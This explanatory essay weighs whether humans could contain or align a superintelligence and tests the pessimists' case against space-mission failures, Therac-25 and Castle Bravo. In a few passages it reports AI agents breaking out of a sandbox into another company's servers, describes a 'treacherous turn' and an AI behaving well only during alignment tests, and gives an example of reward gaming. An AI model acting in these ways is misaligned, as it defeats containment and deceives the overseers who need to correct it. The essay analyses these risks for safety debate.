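# Can Humans Contain or Align a Superintelligence? The Argument from Engineering Failures

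## What does it mean to contain or align a superintelligence?

A superintelligence is an artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. No such system exists. Mathematicians have worried since the early 1950s about how people would control one, and by late 2026 the heads of several AI companies had publicly expressed the same worry. Pessimists point to engineering failures in which experts lost space probes and reactors through small oversights, and they argue that people might not get a second try with a superintelligence. Their opponents think that careful design, lessons from early failures and help from AI itself could be enough to keep a superintelligence under control.

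Definitions of superintelligence differ mainly in how far they assume it exceeds human intelligence. CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* cites a petition that defines it as AI that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The petition comes from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. Max Tegmark, who researches AI at MIT, described a larger gap to CBS, with a cluster of AIs smarter than all eight billion people together. The size of the gap matters for control. People may well be able to contain an AI slightly smarter than they are, but that would tell them little about whether they could contain one smarter than all of humanity combined.

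The best AI systems of late 2026 are much better at some tasks than at others. On 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open since 1859. He had developed the proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and two organisations behind the proof-checking language Lean certified it a day later, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six leading models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

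### Containment, alignment and oversight

Containment means limiting what an AI can reach or affect, whatever its goals are. Alignment means making an AI's goals and conduct fit what people intend. Oversight means that people, or tools they trust, check an AI's work and correct it.

A shop with one cashier can use containment, alignment and oversight. Containment means the owner keeps the money in a safe and doesn't give the cashier the combination, which works whether or not the cashier is honest. The cashier is aligned if they would leave the money alone even with the safe open. Oversight means checking the till against the receipts each evening and talking to the cashier when the sums don't match. For an AI, containment often means a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment in which developers run a system they do not yet trust. Developers pursue alignment mostly through training. Oversight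 means that people or other programs review what the system did.

Containment can fail without alignment failing, and the reverse is also true. If a shop owner leaves the safe open but the cashier is honest, no money goes missing. The same is true if the cashier is a thief but the safe is locked, so the owner can't tell from a full safe whether the cashier is honest. The second case is more worrying for AI, because a clean record behind a good barrier is weak evidence of what the system would do without the barrier. Alignment can also fail without any ill will. If the owner pays a bonus whenever the till balances, the cashier may adjust the receipts to earn it.

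People argued over this distinction in July 2026, after AI agents at OpenAI broke out of their sandbox and into the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI treated the break-in largely as a problem of inadequate sandboxes and supervision. In *AI #178*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that OpenAI needed to improve both, but he called the real problem "severe misalignment", meaning that the agents wanted to finish the task by means they knew nobody had intended. Both descriptions fit, because a tighter sandbox would have stopped the break-in but left the agents just as willing to try.

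Oversight also depends on a correction channel, a means of repairing or stopping a system already in use. The shop owner, for example, can dismiss a cashier. Much of the argument about superintelligence is over whether people would still have any similar power.

### Where the argument comes from

Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that AI would eventually take control from humans, and within a decade the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people would be unable to stop intelligent machines from pursuing their own objectives, according to The Korea Times' *AI industry debate*. I. J. Good gave the idea its modern form in a 1965 essay on the "ultraintelligent machine", which he defined as one that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Good reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could design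 a better one still, in an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Pessimists have doubted ever since that such a machine would be docile, while some optimists are relying on AI to help people work out how to control it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, argued from the early 2000s that a superintelligence would not be benevolent unless somebody worked out how to make it so, and that this was a hard technical problem. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the concern to a wide readership in *Superintelligence* (2014). He sorted safeguards into "capability control" and "motivation selection", which are roughly containment and alignment, and described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and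 stops once nobody can correct it. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares compared the task with engineering problems in space probes, nuclear reactors and computer security.

### The pessimistic argument

Set out as premises, it runs like this:

1. A misaligned superintelligence could defeat containment and resist correction.
2. So some safeguard must work the first time it faces such a system.
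3. Expert projects with this structure often fail through small oversights.
4. AI is no easier than those projects.

Therefore success is unlikely.

The whole argument depends on premise 1. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist, told reporters in August 2026 that he did not believe people could keep control of AIs "in the simple way of just outthinking them so they can't escape", as CNN's Matt Egan reported in *Godfather of AI*. He also said of AI-driven cyberattacks that the attacker needs to succeed only once, while the defender must succeed every time. The same would be true in a sandbox, with the AI as the attacker. Testing the premise means answering three questions: whether people could contain a superintelligence at all, what the AI break-outs of 2026 show, and whether people can supervise a system more capable than themselves.

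Premise 2 adds that if the system can block its own repair, nobody can install a better safeguard after one fails. Such an attempt is a critical try, one whose failure would prevent any further attempt. This premise depends on whether alignment must work on the first attempt, and much of the disagreement between the two camps is about that question.

The word "some" in premise 2 means that defenders need only one of alignment and containment to hold. Suppose, for illustration, that each has a 20 percent chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 4 percent (0.2 × 0.2). But if one cause can defeat both, that chance can be as high as 20 percent. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several safeguards at once, including backups. A superintelligence could be such a cause, since the ability that lets it find a flaw in its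 sandbox would also let it recognise an alignment test and behave well during it.

Premise 3 is a historical claim. No mechanic can reach a probe on its way to Mars, so a mistake that everyone missed on the ground can lose it. Lost space missions test the premise, and so do four disasters that expert review did not prevent: the Chernobyl reactor, the space shuttle Challenger, the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine and the Castle Bravo nuclear test. The word "often" in the premise implies a base rate, meaning the share of comparable cases in which an outcome occurred. A list of famous failures doesn't provide one because it omits the comparable cases that didn't fail.

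Premise 4 then applies this history to AI. Rocket engineers can write down the physics of a rocket, but nobody can yet identify most of what a trained network has learned. However, a developer can run the same test on a model thousands of times, which is impossible with a rocket launch. Whether past engineering failures help predict how AI will go depends on how such differences balance out.

The conclusion is about likelihood, and it applies only if somebody builds a superintelligence. A reader can accept all four premises and conclude that nobody should build one. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar take that position in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which they introduced in September 2026, according to the news site Common Dreams.

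### The case that it can work

People who expect success argue that people can learn from early failures, that capability grows in steps, that AI can help with the work, and that engineers have already made some dangerous technologies reliable.

The point about early failures directly challenges premise 2. Weak systems misbehave in ways that people survive, and developers find something to fix each time. The Hugging Face break-in was a serious, public failure of this sort, and everyone was able to try again afterward. A pessimist will answer that lessons from a weak system may not apply to a strong one. The technical name for this worry is distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which a system was tested and those in which it is used. Bostrom's treacherous turn is an extreme case, in which the condition that changes is whether the AI can get away with misbehaving.

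This is why the claim about steps matters. If each new system is only a little more capable than the last one people tested, each shift is small, and no release has to be the leap into the unknown that premise 2 describes. But small steps help only if people have time between them to find out what went wrong.

The newest evidence on timing comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. After eleven weeks of investigating Anthropic's internal research, METR estimated that the company's benchmark scores had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out what a doubling would imply. (She works at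 METR but took no part in the assessment.)

In Cotra's simple model, capability is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. The growth of training compute did not accelerate, so efficiency had to grow more than twice as fast as before. To allow for uncertainty, she uses a range of two to three times. Finding better algorithms takes research labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress is proportional to the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold speed-up takes four to nine times as much labour. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so she raises her estimate to about tenfold. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated their own gain at about twelvefold. If the acceleration compounds, Cotra's "naive extrapolation" reaches superintelligence within a year.

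That conclusion relies heavily on one ratio. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), so outsiders cannot check how much of the speed-up AI caused. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam objects to this whole style of forecasting. He points to data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in-house, where work is messier than any benchmark. Between June and October 2026, the length of real task that OpenAI's systems could finish with 80 percent success grew far more slowly than the well-known forecasts implied. If Naam is right, developers will have much longer to learn from each step than Cotra's extrapolation would give them. However, Anthropic, where METR measured the acceleration, has not released comparable data.

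A tenfold gain in research labour, if real, could also go into safety research. This is the third claim, and it repeats Good's proviso. AI research labour is most useful where someone can check the answer. The Riemann proof runs to about 17 million lines in computer-readable form, and no human yet fully understands it, but a program could verify it because mathematicians had already agreed on what the theorem states. Researchers have no such agreed statement of what it means for an AI to be trustworthy. In November METR had models design new AI evaluations, which is a form of safety work, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). So for now AI appears to help least with the part of safety research that depends on judgment, though this result comes from one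 task and one set of models and could soon be out of date.

The last claim is a response to premise 3. Airliners were once dangerous and now seldom crash, and a fair account of engineering's record has to include them. Pessimists reply that aviation became safer because engineers learned from crashes, so the dispute again depends on whether AI developers will have any accidents to learn from. Settling it requires knowing which safety practices have worked in other fields and which of those AI developers can use.

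### Who holds which view in late 2026

Few of the public figures belong clearly to one side. Hinton accepts something close to premise 1 and has given up on outwitting a superintelligence, but he still hopes to escape the conclusion by aligning AI before one arrives. He has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 percent, and in August he said that people must work out how to make these systems "care about us more than they care about themselves". He thought this might be possible "because we're still in control". Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term "artificial general intelligence", also wants developers to instil morals in AI; he told Egan that today's models are amoral rather than evil.

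Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, comes closer to the full pessimistic argument. On 8 September he wrote of the companies, "They can't even align or control their AIs today," and added that future systems would be smarter and harder to understand. He thinks success would be unsafe too, because it would leave obedient superintelligences in the hands of a tiny group. Tegmark told CBS News the same month that if there is a "completely unfettered race" to build such machines, the probability of losing control in the next few decades is "way above 50%". He did not give those odds for a world that slows down.

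Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's AI work, wrote in an essay published on 22 November that he finds it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence "1,000 times smarter", or of AI that improves itself without constraint, according to Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'*. He strongly believes that a good outcome is possible if the whole industry departs from its "default path". Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, agreed with the essay's main point but complained that Wang never says what the other path is, or that Meta will slow down. The complaint is fair, because Wang endorses premise 1 but offers no safeguard.

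Others reject the starting point. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told CBS News in September that today's systems are "nowhere near" the general capabilities of humans. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, responding to the November debate, saw no risk of superintelligence coming and was concerned instead about the people who control the software. The Riemann proof, two months after Mitchell spoke, makes a low opinion of AI's mathematical ability hard to defend, but her claim was about general ability, and Epoch's workplace tests still lend it some support. The International AI Safety Report 2026, which drew on more than 100 independent experts, found early signs of some of the capabilities relevant to loss of control, but not at levels that could enable it. It described the likelihood, nature and timing of the risk as "unusually ambiguous".

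## How have small mistakes destroyed space missions?

Premise 3 of the pessimistic argument holds that expert projects often fail through small oversights when nobody can make repairs afterward, and spacecraft are the favourite examples. Eliezer Yudkowsky opens his essay *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* with the Viking 1 lander and then discusses Mars Observer. The first Ariane 5 rocket and Mars Climate Orbiter are equally well known among engineers. Investigators found quite different mistakes behind the four losses, and some of their findings contradict the popular accounts.

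### Viking 1: a repair that cut off all later repairs

Viking 1 landed on Mars on 20 July 1976 and was expected to work for 90 days. Six years later it was still sending pictures and weather readings, and its stored program could keep its antenna aimed at Earth until 1994. *Telecommunications and Data Acquisition Systems Support for the Viking 1975 Mission* (Mudgway, 1983) gives the fullest official account of how the mission ended, although it is a report on the tracking network, not a formal inquiry.

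By 1982 one of the lander's two radio receivers had failed. The other was permanently connected to the high-gain antenna, a dish that had to point at Earth, and couldn't use the low-gain antenna, which needs no careful aiming. Every command from Earth therefore had to arrive through the dish, including any command to fix the program that aimed it. That program had become a single point of failure, meaning one part whose failure loses the whole system.

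In January 1982 the team sent up a routine in case the lander's last receiver failed. If about eight weeks passed without a signal from Earth, the lander would start transmitting by itself. This was a sensible backup for a failed receiver, but it used the same dish, so it offered no protection if the dish was pointed the wrong way.

Meanwhile the batteries were wearing out. Three of the four had trouble holding a charge, and in August a panel of specialists recommended a new charging routine. One change was to discharge the batteries to a known voltage instead of for a fixed time. On 19 November a station in Australia transmitted the new commands. The lander should have replied during the same session, but no signal came.

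Engineers first suspected that low voltage had tripped a switch, and they tried to close it. About a week after the update, they found the real fault. Someone had written the new battery sequence over the antenna's pointing parameters in memory, so the lander was using battery settings to point its dish. The dish kept moving on schedule, but it pointed at Earth only by chance, on certain days.

Mudgway describes the team's checks but does not explain how this got past them. Before each transmission, operators confirmed that the station had loaded the right string of bits and would send it at the right time. These checks could catch a garbled command, but not a correctly transmitted one that would overwrite something important when it arrived. An undated article by the amateur-radio group AMSAT attributes the slip to earlier software changes that had not matched the team's chart of what was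 stored where. Mudgway does not confirm this, though it would fit the small staff, obsolete equipment and sparse documentation he describes.

The rescue attempt also involved mistakes. Engineers used an old simulation of the lander to work out where its dish would point if the lander read the battery numbers as angles, and they transmitted at high power through the edges of the dish's beam. On 9 December they discovered that they had left a required 256-bit sequence out of three sets of commands, which made all three useless. By February they had automated the work, and in one session they sent 312 commands. They received no reply and never detected the lander's automatic transmission. NASA ended the mission in March 1983. A month later, the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission, still planned one last listening session for May, according to JPL's *Attempts to Communicate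 to Viking Lander 1 Concluded* (1983).

The loss was modest, because the lander had lasted about 25 times as long as planned and its batteries might soon have ended the mission anyway. Yudkowsky is interested in how a mistake destroyed the means of correcting mistakes, and Mudgway's account supports him on that point. But Yudkowsky wrongly dates the update to 11 November and wrongly describes the dish as pointing at the Viking orbiter, which controllers had switched off in 1980.

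### Mars Observer: eleven months in a condition nobody had tested

NASA launched Mars Observer in September 1992 to study Mars from orbit for a full Martian year. Its main engines burned monomethyl hydrazine fuel with nitrogen tetroxide, an oxidiser that ignites it on contact. To push both out of their tanks, the spacecraft had to release high-pressure helium through small explosive valves. It began that automatic sequence on 21 August 1993, 68 hours before the engines were to slow it into orbit.

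The sequence first switched off the transmitter, because engineers feared that the shock from the valves might damage its amplifier tubes. The signal should have returned after 14 minutes, but nobody has heard from the spacecraft since.

The Mars Observer Mission Failure Investigation Board (1993) had no wreckage and no data, so it had to work by elimination. It began with about 60 possible failures and discarded those that the tank sequence could not have triggered, those that would have taken longer than 14 minutes, and those that would have let the spacecraft be heard again. This left one "most probable" cause and three others that the board could not exclude.

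In the most probable account, the trouble began in the pipes that carried helium to both tanks. During the cruise, sealed valves isolated the fuel tank from these pipes, but the oxidiser tank had only check valves, which are meant to let fluid through in one direction. The board estimated that one or two grams of oxidiser could have seeped backward through working check valves in 11 months and condensed in the cold pipes. When the explosive valves opened, the helium would have swept this liquid into the fuel line.

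The board calculated that burning only about 20 milligrams of oxidiser with fuel gives off enough heat to warm a centimetre of the titanium pipe by 500°C, and above 500°C the metal loses almost all its strength. A burst pipe would have vented helium and set the spacecraft spinning, perhaps at 30 to 50 degrees per second. At that rate it could not have kept an antenna pointed at Earth or its solar panels in sunlight. Leaking fuel would also have damaged the wiring.

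The evidence for this account is decent but incomplete. JPL tested valves of the same types and measured a leak as large as the theory requires. An Air Force laboratory then mixed the two liquids in similar pipework, and most trials produced no pressure pulse. One trial with four grams of oxidiser produced strong pulses and bulged the steel tubing. The other possible causes the board named were a pressure regulator stuck open, an explosive charge that shot out of its valve into a tank, and a short circuit in the power supply. JPL ran its own investigation and identified three ways the propulsion system alone might have burst, according to its *Potential Causes of the Loss of Mars Observer Identified*.

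The leaking valves had gone unnoticed because the propulsion design came from satellites that orbit Earth. Their pipes stay warm and operators purge them regularly, so a slow leak does no harm. The manufacturer accepted the check valves for Mars through "qualification by similarity", meaning that it approved them because they resembled valves that had already flown. The board called this reasoning a "heritage trap".

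A change in the mission plan made things worse. Engineers originally planned to pressurise the tanks five days after launch, according to *Final Report Issued on Mars Observer Loss*, a summary from the American Institute of Physics. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that the team then decided it would need no major manoeuvre before Mars, so full pressure could wait. The decision was reasonable by itself, but it meant that the valves had to hold for eleven months instead of five days.

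In Yudkowsky's version, fuel and oxidiser vapours both leaked, and they exploded "when the engine was restarted" for a course correction. The board's probable cause involves a leak of oxidiser only. No engine was running, and none was due to run for almost three days. Opening the helium valves would have been enough to bring the liquids together.

He uses the case to show that tests on Earth could not faithfully reproduce eleven months of leakage in zero gravity. He is partly right, since the Air Force trials could not simulate weightlessness. But after the loss, JPL found the leak in laboratory bench tests that lasted no more than about 300 hours, and engineers could have run the same tests before launch. If the board's account is correct, Mars Observer is weak evidence that some dangers are undetectable in advance, and better evidence that people don't test what they believe earlier missions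 have already tested.

The board also thought that if the transmitter had stayed on and controllers had opened the valves one step at a time, they might well have caught the fault and corrected it. Engineers had never tested whether the amplifier tubes could survive the shock, but they rated the risk as very low. They still turned off their only source of data from the spacecraft to protect the tubes, during one of the most dangerous quarter-hours of the flight.

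### Ariane 5: two computers with the same flaw

Europe's Ariane 5 rocket first flew on 4 June 1996. About 37 seconds after ignition began, it swung off course, broke up and destroyed itself along with the four Cluster science satellites it carried. Unlike the Mars Observer board, the investigators had wreckage to examine. They recovered both of the rocket's navigation units near the launch site and read the fault from their memory. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) therefore describes the chain of events as established "beyond reasonable doubt".

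The navigation units measured the rocket's position and movement, and the main computer used their data to steer. Engineers had taken the units' software almost unchanged from the older Ariane 4. One part of it aligned the sensors on the launch pad and had no purpose after lift-off. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight so that the crew could restart a countdown that stopped in its last seconds without realigning the sensors, which took 45 minutes or more. Ariane crews had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 didn't need it, but the engineers left it in, presumably because they saw no reason to change software that worked.

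The alignment code calculated the rocket's "horizontal bias", which depended on its horizontal speed. It computed this as a 64-bit floating-point number, which can hold enormous values, and then converted it to a 16-bit signed integer. Sixteen bits can represent only 2¹⁶ = 65,536 values, half of them negative, so the integer had to fall between −32,768 and 32,767.

Suppose the value reached 10,000 at some point in an Ariane 4 flight, well below the limit of 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast, so its value at the same moment would be about 50,000, which is too large to fit. These values are illustrative, but the factor of five comes from the board. When the actual value exceeded the limit, the conversion failed and the software raised an error.

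The rocket could have survived the error, because the alignment results no longer mattered. But the specification required the unit to shut down its processor after any error of this kind, and the unit could not restart in flight because it had no practical way to recalculate the rocket's orientation.

The rocket had a backup navigation unit with identical hardware and software, which failed first. The active unit failed for the same reason about 0.05 seconds later and sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which treated it as flight data. The computer then swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go to correct a turn that had never happened, and the force of the air tore the rocket apart.

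This was a common-cause failure. A second unit protects a rocket against random faults, such as a broken component, but two copies of one program will make the same mistake when they receive the same data. The board traced the design to the Ariane programme's habit of planning only for random hardware failures. It recommended assuming that software is faulty until the best available methods have shown it to be correct.

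The engineers had searched the code for conversions that might overflow and found seven variables at risk. They protected only four because the computer had a workload limit of 80 percent. They left the other three unprotected because they believed these were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety, which was true of horizontal bias on Ariane 4. Partners at several levels of the project approved the decision and also agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the units' specification.

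The specification did not include the flight path, so the supplier had no instruction to test against it. Later simulations of the full flight could have revealed the fault. The project had planned to include real navigation units in these simulations, but in 1992 it replaced them with software models, partly because it doubted the accuracy of the artificial signals and partly because the units had passed their own tests. The board accepted that the reasons were technically valid but thought the decision was wrong. After the loss, investigators ran the real software with the real flight path and reproduced the failure.

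### Mars Climate Orbiter: two teams and two units

NASA built Mars Climate Orbiter under a policy called "Faster, Better, Cheaper", according to the second report of the Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board. The spacecraft was meant to study the Martian weather and relay signals from a lander. On 23 September 1999 it fired its engine to enter orbit and passed behind the planet, and NASA never regained contact. The Mars Program Independent Assessment Team, which reviewed NASA's Mars missions, found that a navigation error had sent the spacecraft into the atmosphere. The mishap board's first report, released that November, traced the error to a mismatch of units.

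The spacecraft steadied itself with spinning wheels. It periodically had to fire small thrusters to slow them, and each firing pushed it slightly off its path. Software at Lockheed Martin, which built and operated the spacecraft, calculated the impulse of each firing (force multiplied by duration). Navigators at JPL entered the result into their trajectory model. The written interface specification between the teams required newton-seconds, but the software produced pound-force seconds.

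One pound-force is about 4.45 newtons, so a firing with an impulse of 4.45 newton-seconds reached JPL as the number 1. The navigators' model treated this as 1 newton-second and therefore included only 22 percent of each push.

For example, if the thrusters change the spacecraft's speed by one centimetre per second early in the cruise and the model counts only 0.22 centimetres per second, it misses 0.78. After 200 days, or about 17.3 million seconds, the spacecraft is 135 kilometres from where the model puts it (0.0078 metres per second × 17.3 million seconds). The real error came from many firings over nine months, and tracking from Earth corrected part of it. The error grew too slowly to notice on any one day, but it was easily large enough to matter by the time the spacecraft reached Mars.

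Two other things made the error larger. The spacecraft had solar panels on only one side, so sunlight kept turning it and the thrusters fired 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators had expected. Radio tracking measures speed best along the line between Earth and the spacecraft, and most of the unrecorded push was across that line.

When the navigators planned the last course correction in September, they expected the spacecraft to pass 226 kilometres above Mars at its closest. Over the following week, their estimates fell to between 150 and 170 kilometres. About an hour before the engine fired, they used new tracking data and got an estimate as low as 110 kilometres. Engineers believed the spacecraft could survive at altitudes down to about 80 kilometres. After it was lost, they repeated the calculation with the right units and found that its closest altitude would have been 57 kilometres.

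The navigators noticed that something was wrong months before the spacecraft arrived. Formatting faults had kept them from using the thruster files until April 1999, and within about a week of starting to use them they saw that the figures seemed to understate the thrusters' effect. They discussed this with colleagues by email and informally, but nobody entered it into the project's formal system for reporting anomalies, which would have required someone to find an answer. Shortly before arrival, the team also discussed an emergency manoeuvre to raise the spacecraft's approach path, but the project had not prepared properly for one, and the spacecraft never performed it.

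Testing could have caught the mistake beforehand. The interface document specified the correct unit, so comparing the software's output with a hand calculation would have exposed the error, a factor of 4.45. The board found that the project had not adequately tested this software end to end. The software ran on the ground, and reviewers had concentrated on the software aboard the spacecraft.

### Which of these were simple oversights?

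Each loss has one main mechanism, though in most of them a second one helped.

| Mission | Main mechanism | What else contributed | A check that could have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viking 1 | Lost correction channel | The automatic transmission shared the misdirected dish | Comparing the update's memory locations with those in use |
| Mars Observer (probable cause) | Untested condition | The transmitter was off at the critical moment | A long leak test on cold valves |
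| Ariane 5 flight 501 | Common-cause failure | No test used Ariane 5's flight path | A ground test with simulated flight data |
| Mars Climate Orbiter | Mismatch between teams | Warnings stayed outside the formal system | Checking the software's output against the interface document |

The original mistakes on Viking 1 and Mars Climate Orbiter can fairly be called simple oversights. Somebody chose the wrong memory locations on Viking 1, and somebody left out a unit conversion on Mars Climate Orbiter. A colleague who looked at the right line could have fixed either mistake in minutes.

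"Small mistake" is a poor description of what destroyed Ariane 5. Engineers identified the dangerous variable, considered it and decided with their partners' agreement to leave it unprotected. *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Le Lann, 1996) treats the loss as a case study in system engineering, which is a better emphasis than the faulty conversion. The label is too definite for Mars Observer, because nobody knows for certain what happened. If the board's probable cause is right, the fault lay in a series of decisions to trust old equipment in a new setting. Even on Mars Climate Orbiter, the slip explains only how the error began, not why it persisted for months after people had seen signs of it.

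Premise 3 therefore needs rewording. The faults were physically tiny: a few misplaced numbers, a gram or two of liquid, one failed conversion. The human errors behind them were often larger and more deliberate, and several came from relying on experience that no longer applied. Ariane 4's flight path and the usual practices for Earth satellites were good guides until conditions changed, a problem known as distribution shift. In one respect this is worse for the optimists than carelessness would be, because a careful engineer relying on a good record can still make this kind of mistake.

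But none of the four checks in the last column of the table needed knowledge or equipment that the engineers lacked. The Ariane 5 project had planned almost exactly the right test and then dropped it. This counts against the stronger pessimistic reading, that no one can find such faults beforehand.

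## Why did expert review not prevent Chernobyl, Challenger, Therac-25 and Castle Bravo?

If engineers could have found the faults that destroyed those spacecraft, expert reviewers should have found them too. Four other disasters show some of the ways review can fail. Before Chernobyl, Challenger and Therac-25, somebody had reported signs of danger months or years ahead. Only the Castle Bravo nuclear test disaster depended on a fact that nobody knew, and that fact explains less of the harm than people usually suppose.

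### Castle Bravo: a reaction the designers left out

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb design at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Planners expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test*. The explosion remains the largest the United States has produced.

The fuel in the Castle Bravo bomb was a solid compound of lithium and heavy hydrogen. Neutrons turn the isotope lithium-6 into tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily and releases a lot of energy. Only 40 percent of the lithium was lithium-6, according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*. The rest was lithium-7, which the designers thought was inert. But a fast enough neutron also splits lithium-7 into tritium and helium, and the explosion produced many fast neutrons. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, treats the test as a warning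 that nature can contain deadly possibilities that outstanding scientists fail to anticipate.

Fallout reached inhabited atolls within hours, and about 665 islanders received excessive doses of radiation. Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), in *Castle Bravo*, a history published by the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, found that the designers had calculated before the test that the yield might reach 15 megatons. They thought this unlikely but told the test's commanders to allow for it, so the lithium alone does not explain the exposures. William Ogle, who led the scientific group, had already set the distances for aircraft for an even larger explosion, which may have saved the crews.

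Kunkle and Ristvet also argue that fallout would have reached the atolls at the expected yield, because the size of a mushroom cloud depends only weakly on the yield. A 7-megaton test that April produced a cloud nearly as large as Bravo's. The head of the Atomic Energy Commission blamed an unexpected change in the wind, but the forecast was off by only about 10 degrees, which was within the normal error. Kunkle worked at Los Alamos, which designed the bomb, so he might have had reason to play down its mistake. But the laboratory looks no better if the islanders would have been in danger even had the bomb worked as planned. Besides missing a nuclear reaction, the planners left too little margin for errors they knew their forecasts could contain.

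Physicists had got a more important calculation right eight years earlier. In *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (1946), Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller asked whether a nuclear explosion could start a fusion reaction in atmospheric nitrogen that would spread around the world. Even assuming that nitrogen fuses more readily than they thought likely, they found that the heated air would radiate energy away faster than fusion could supply it, so the reaction would die out.

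Whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere was an easier kind of question than Bravo's yield. To predict the yield, the designers had to include every important reaction, and leaving one out ruined the answer. Konopinski and his colleagues needed only to show that energy losses would exceed gains even under assumptions that favored ignition. Their success shows that experts can sometimes get a critical try right by calculation alone, but it is weak evidence of how often they can, since nobody would be alive to record a failure. The three physicists wanted further work because their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

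### Therac-25: patients reported burns for ten months

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada, some of whom died of their injuries. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the accidents from lawsuits and government records.

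The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. X-ray treatment required an electron beam about 100 times as strong, which the machine fired at a metal target to produce X-rays. A filter then spread out and weakened the X-rays. A turntable moved the target and filter into place. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, it struck the patient directly. On the older Therac-20, separate circuits and mechanical interlocks prevented this. AECL left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software that a single programmer had written.

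In March 1986 a Therac-25 operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. She quickly corrected the entry and started the treatment. The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets, but the program checked for changes only during the first part of that time, so it missed her correction. One part of the program moved the turntable to the electron position while another left the beam at X-ray strength.

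The screen showed "Malfunction 54", which the hospital's manuals did not explain, and indicated that the patient had received too little radiation. The operator was used to harmless faults, so she pressed the key to proceed. The patient was getting up to find help when the second dose hit him. The operator could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. He died five months later. In April the same operator made the same correction with another patient, who died within three weeks.

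Nobody had identified the Therac-25's timing fault until a hospital physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the machine's operator and found that they could reproduce it by typing fast enough. AECL's engineers had tried and failed to reproduce the fault, and succeeded only after Hager told them about the typing speed.

But AECL had received repeated warnings. After the first overdose, in Georgia, the hospital's physicist asked whether the machine could release an unspread beam, and the company told him it could not. After the second, in Ontario, AECL suspected a faulty switch. It couldn't reproduce the failure, yet it claimed that its repair had made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. A consultant and Canada's radiation regulator both wanted an independent check on the turntable's position, but AECL did not install one. When a hospital in Yakima, Washington, reported another injury, the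 company replied that an overdose was impossible and that there had apparently been no similar cases. The Yakima staff believed this partly because of AECL's claim about how much safer the repair had made the machine.

AECL's original safety analysis had the same false precision. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹, or one in 100 billion, and left out programming errors. Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, writes that in every software-related accident she has studied, somebody had used a risk assessment to argue that the accident couldn't happen. She thinks people trust a calculated number more than they trust experience.

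The Therac-20 had the same software fault as the Therac-25, but it harmed nobody because its hardware stopped the beam each time the fault occurred. At the University of Chicago, its fuses blew whenever a new class of students began using the machine, because beginners made unusual corrections. AECL had therefore removed a working safeguard from the Therac-25 without knowing how often it was needed.

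The company also had several chances to learn, unlike the builders of a space probe. The US regulator declared the Therac-25 defective in May 1986, but the machine stayed in use while AECL revised its repair plan. A different software fault caused the sixth overdose in January 1987. Early failures that a project can survive help only if someone investigates them properly and has the power to stop the machine.

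### Chernobyl: the emergency shutdown could raise the power

Control rods absorb neutrons, so inserting them should slow a reactor's chain reaction. On 26 April 1986, the operators of Chernobyl's fourth reactor pressed the emergency button to insert the rods. Three seconds later, alarms signalled that the power was rising rapidly, and within ten seconds the reactor was breaking apart.

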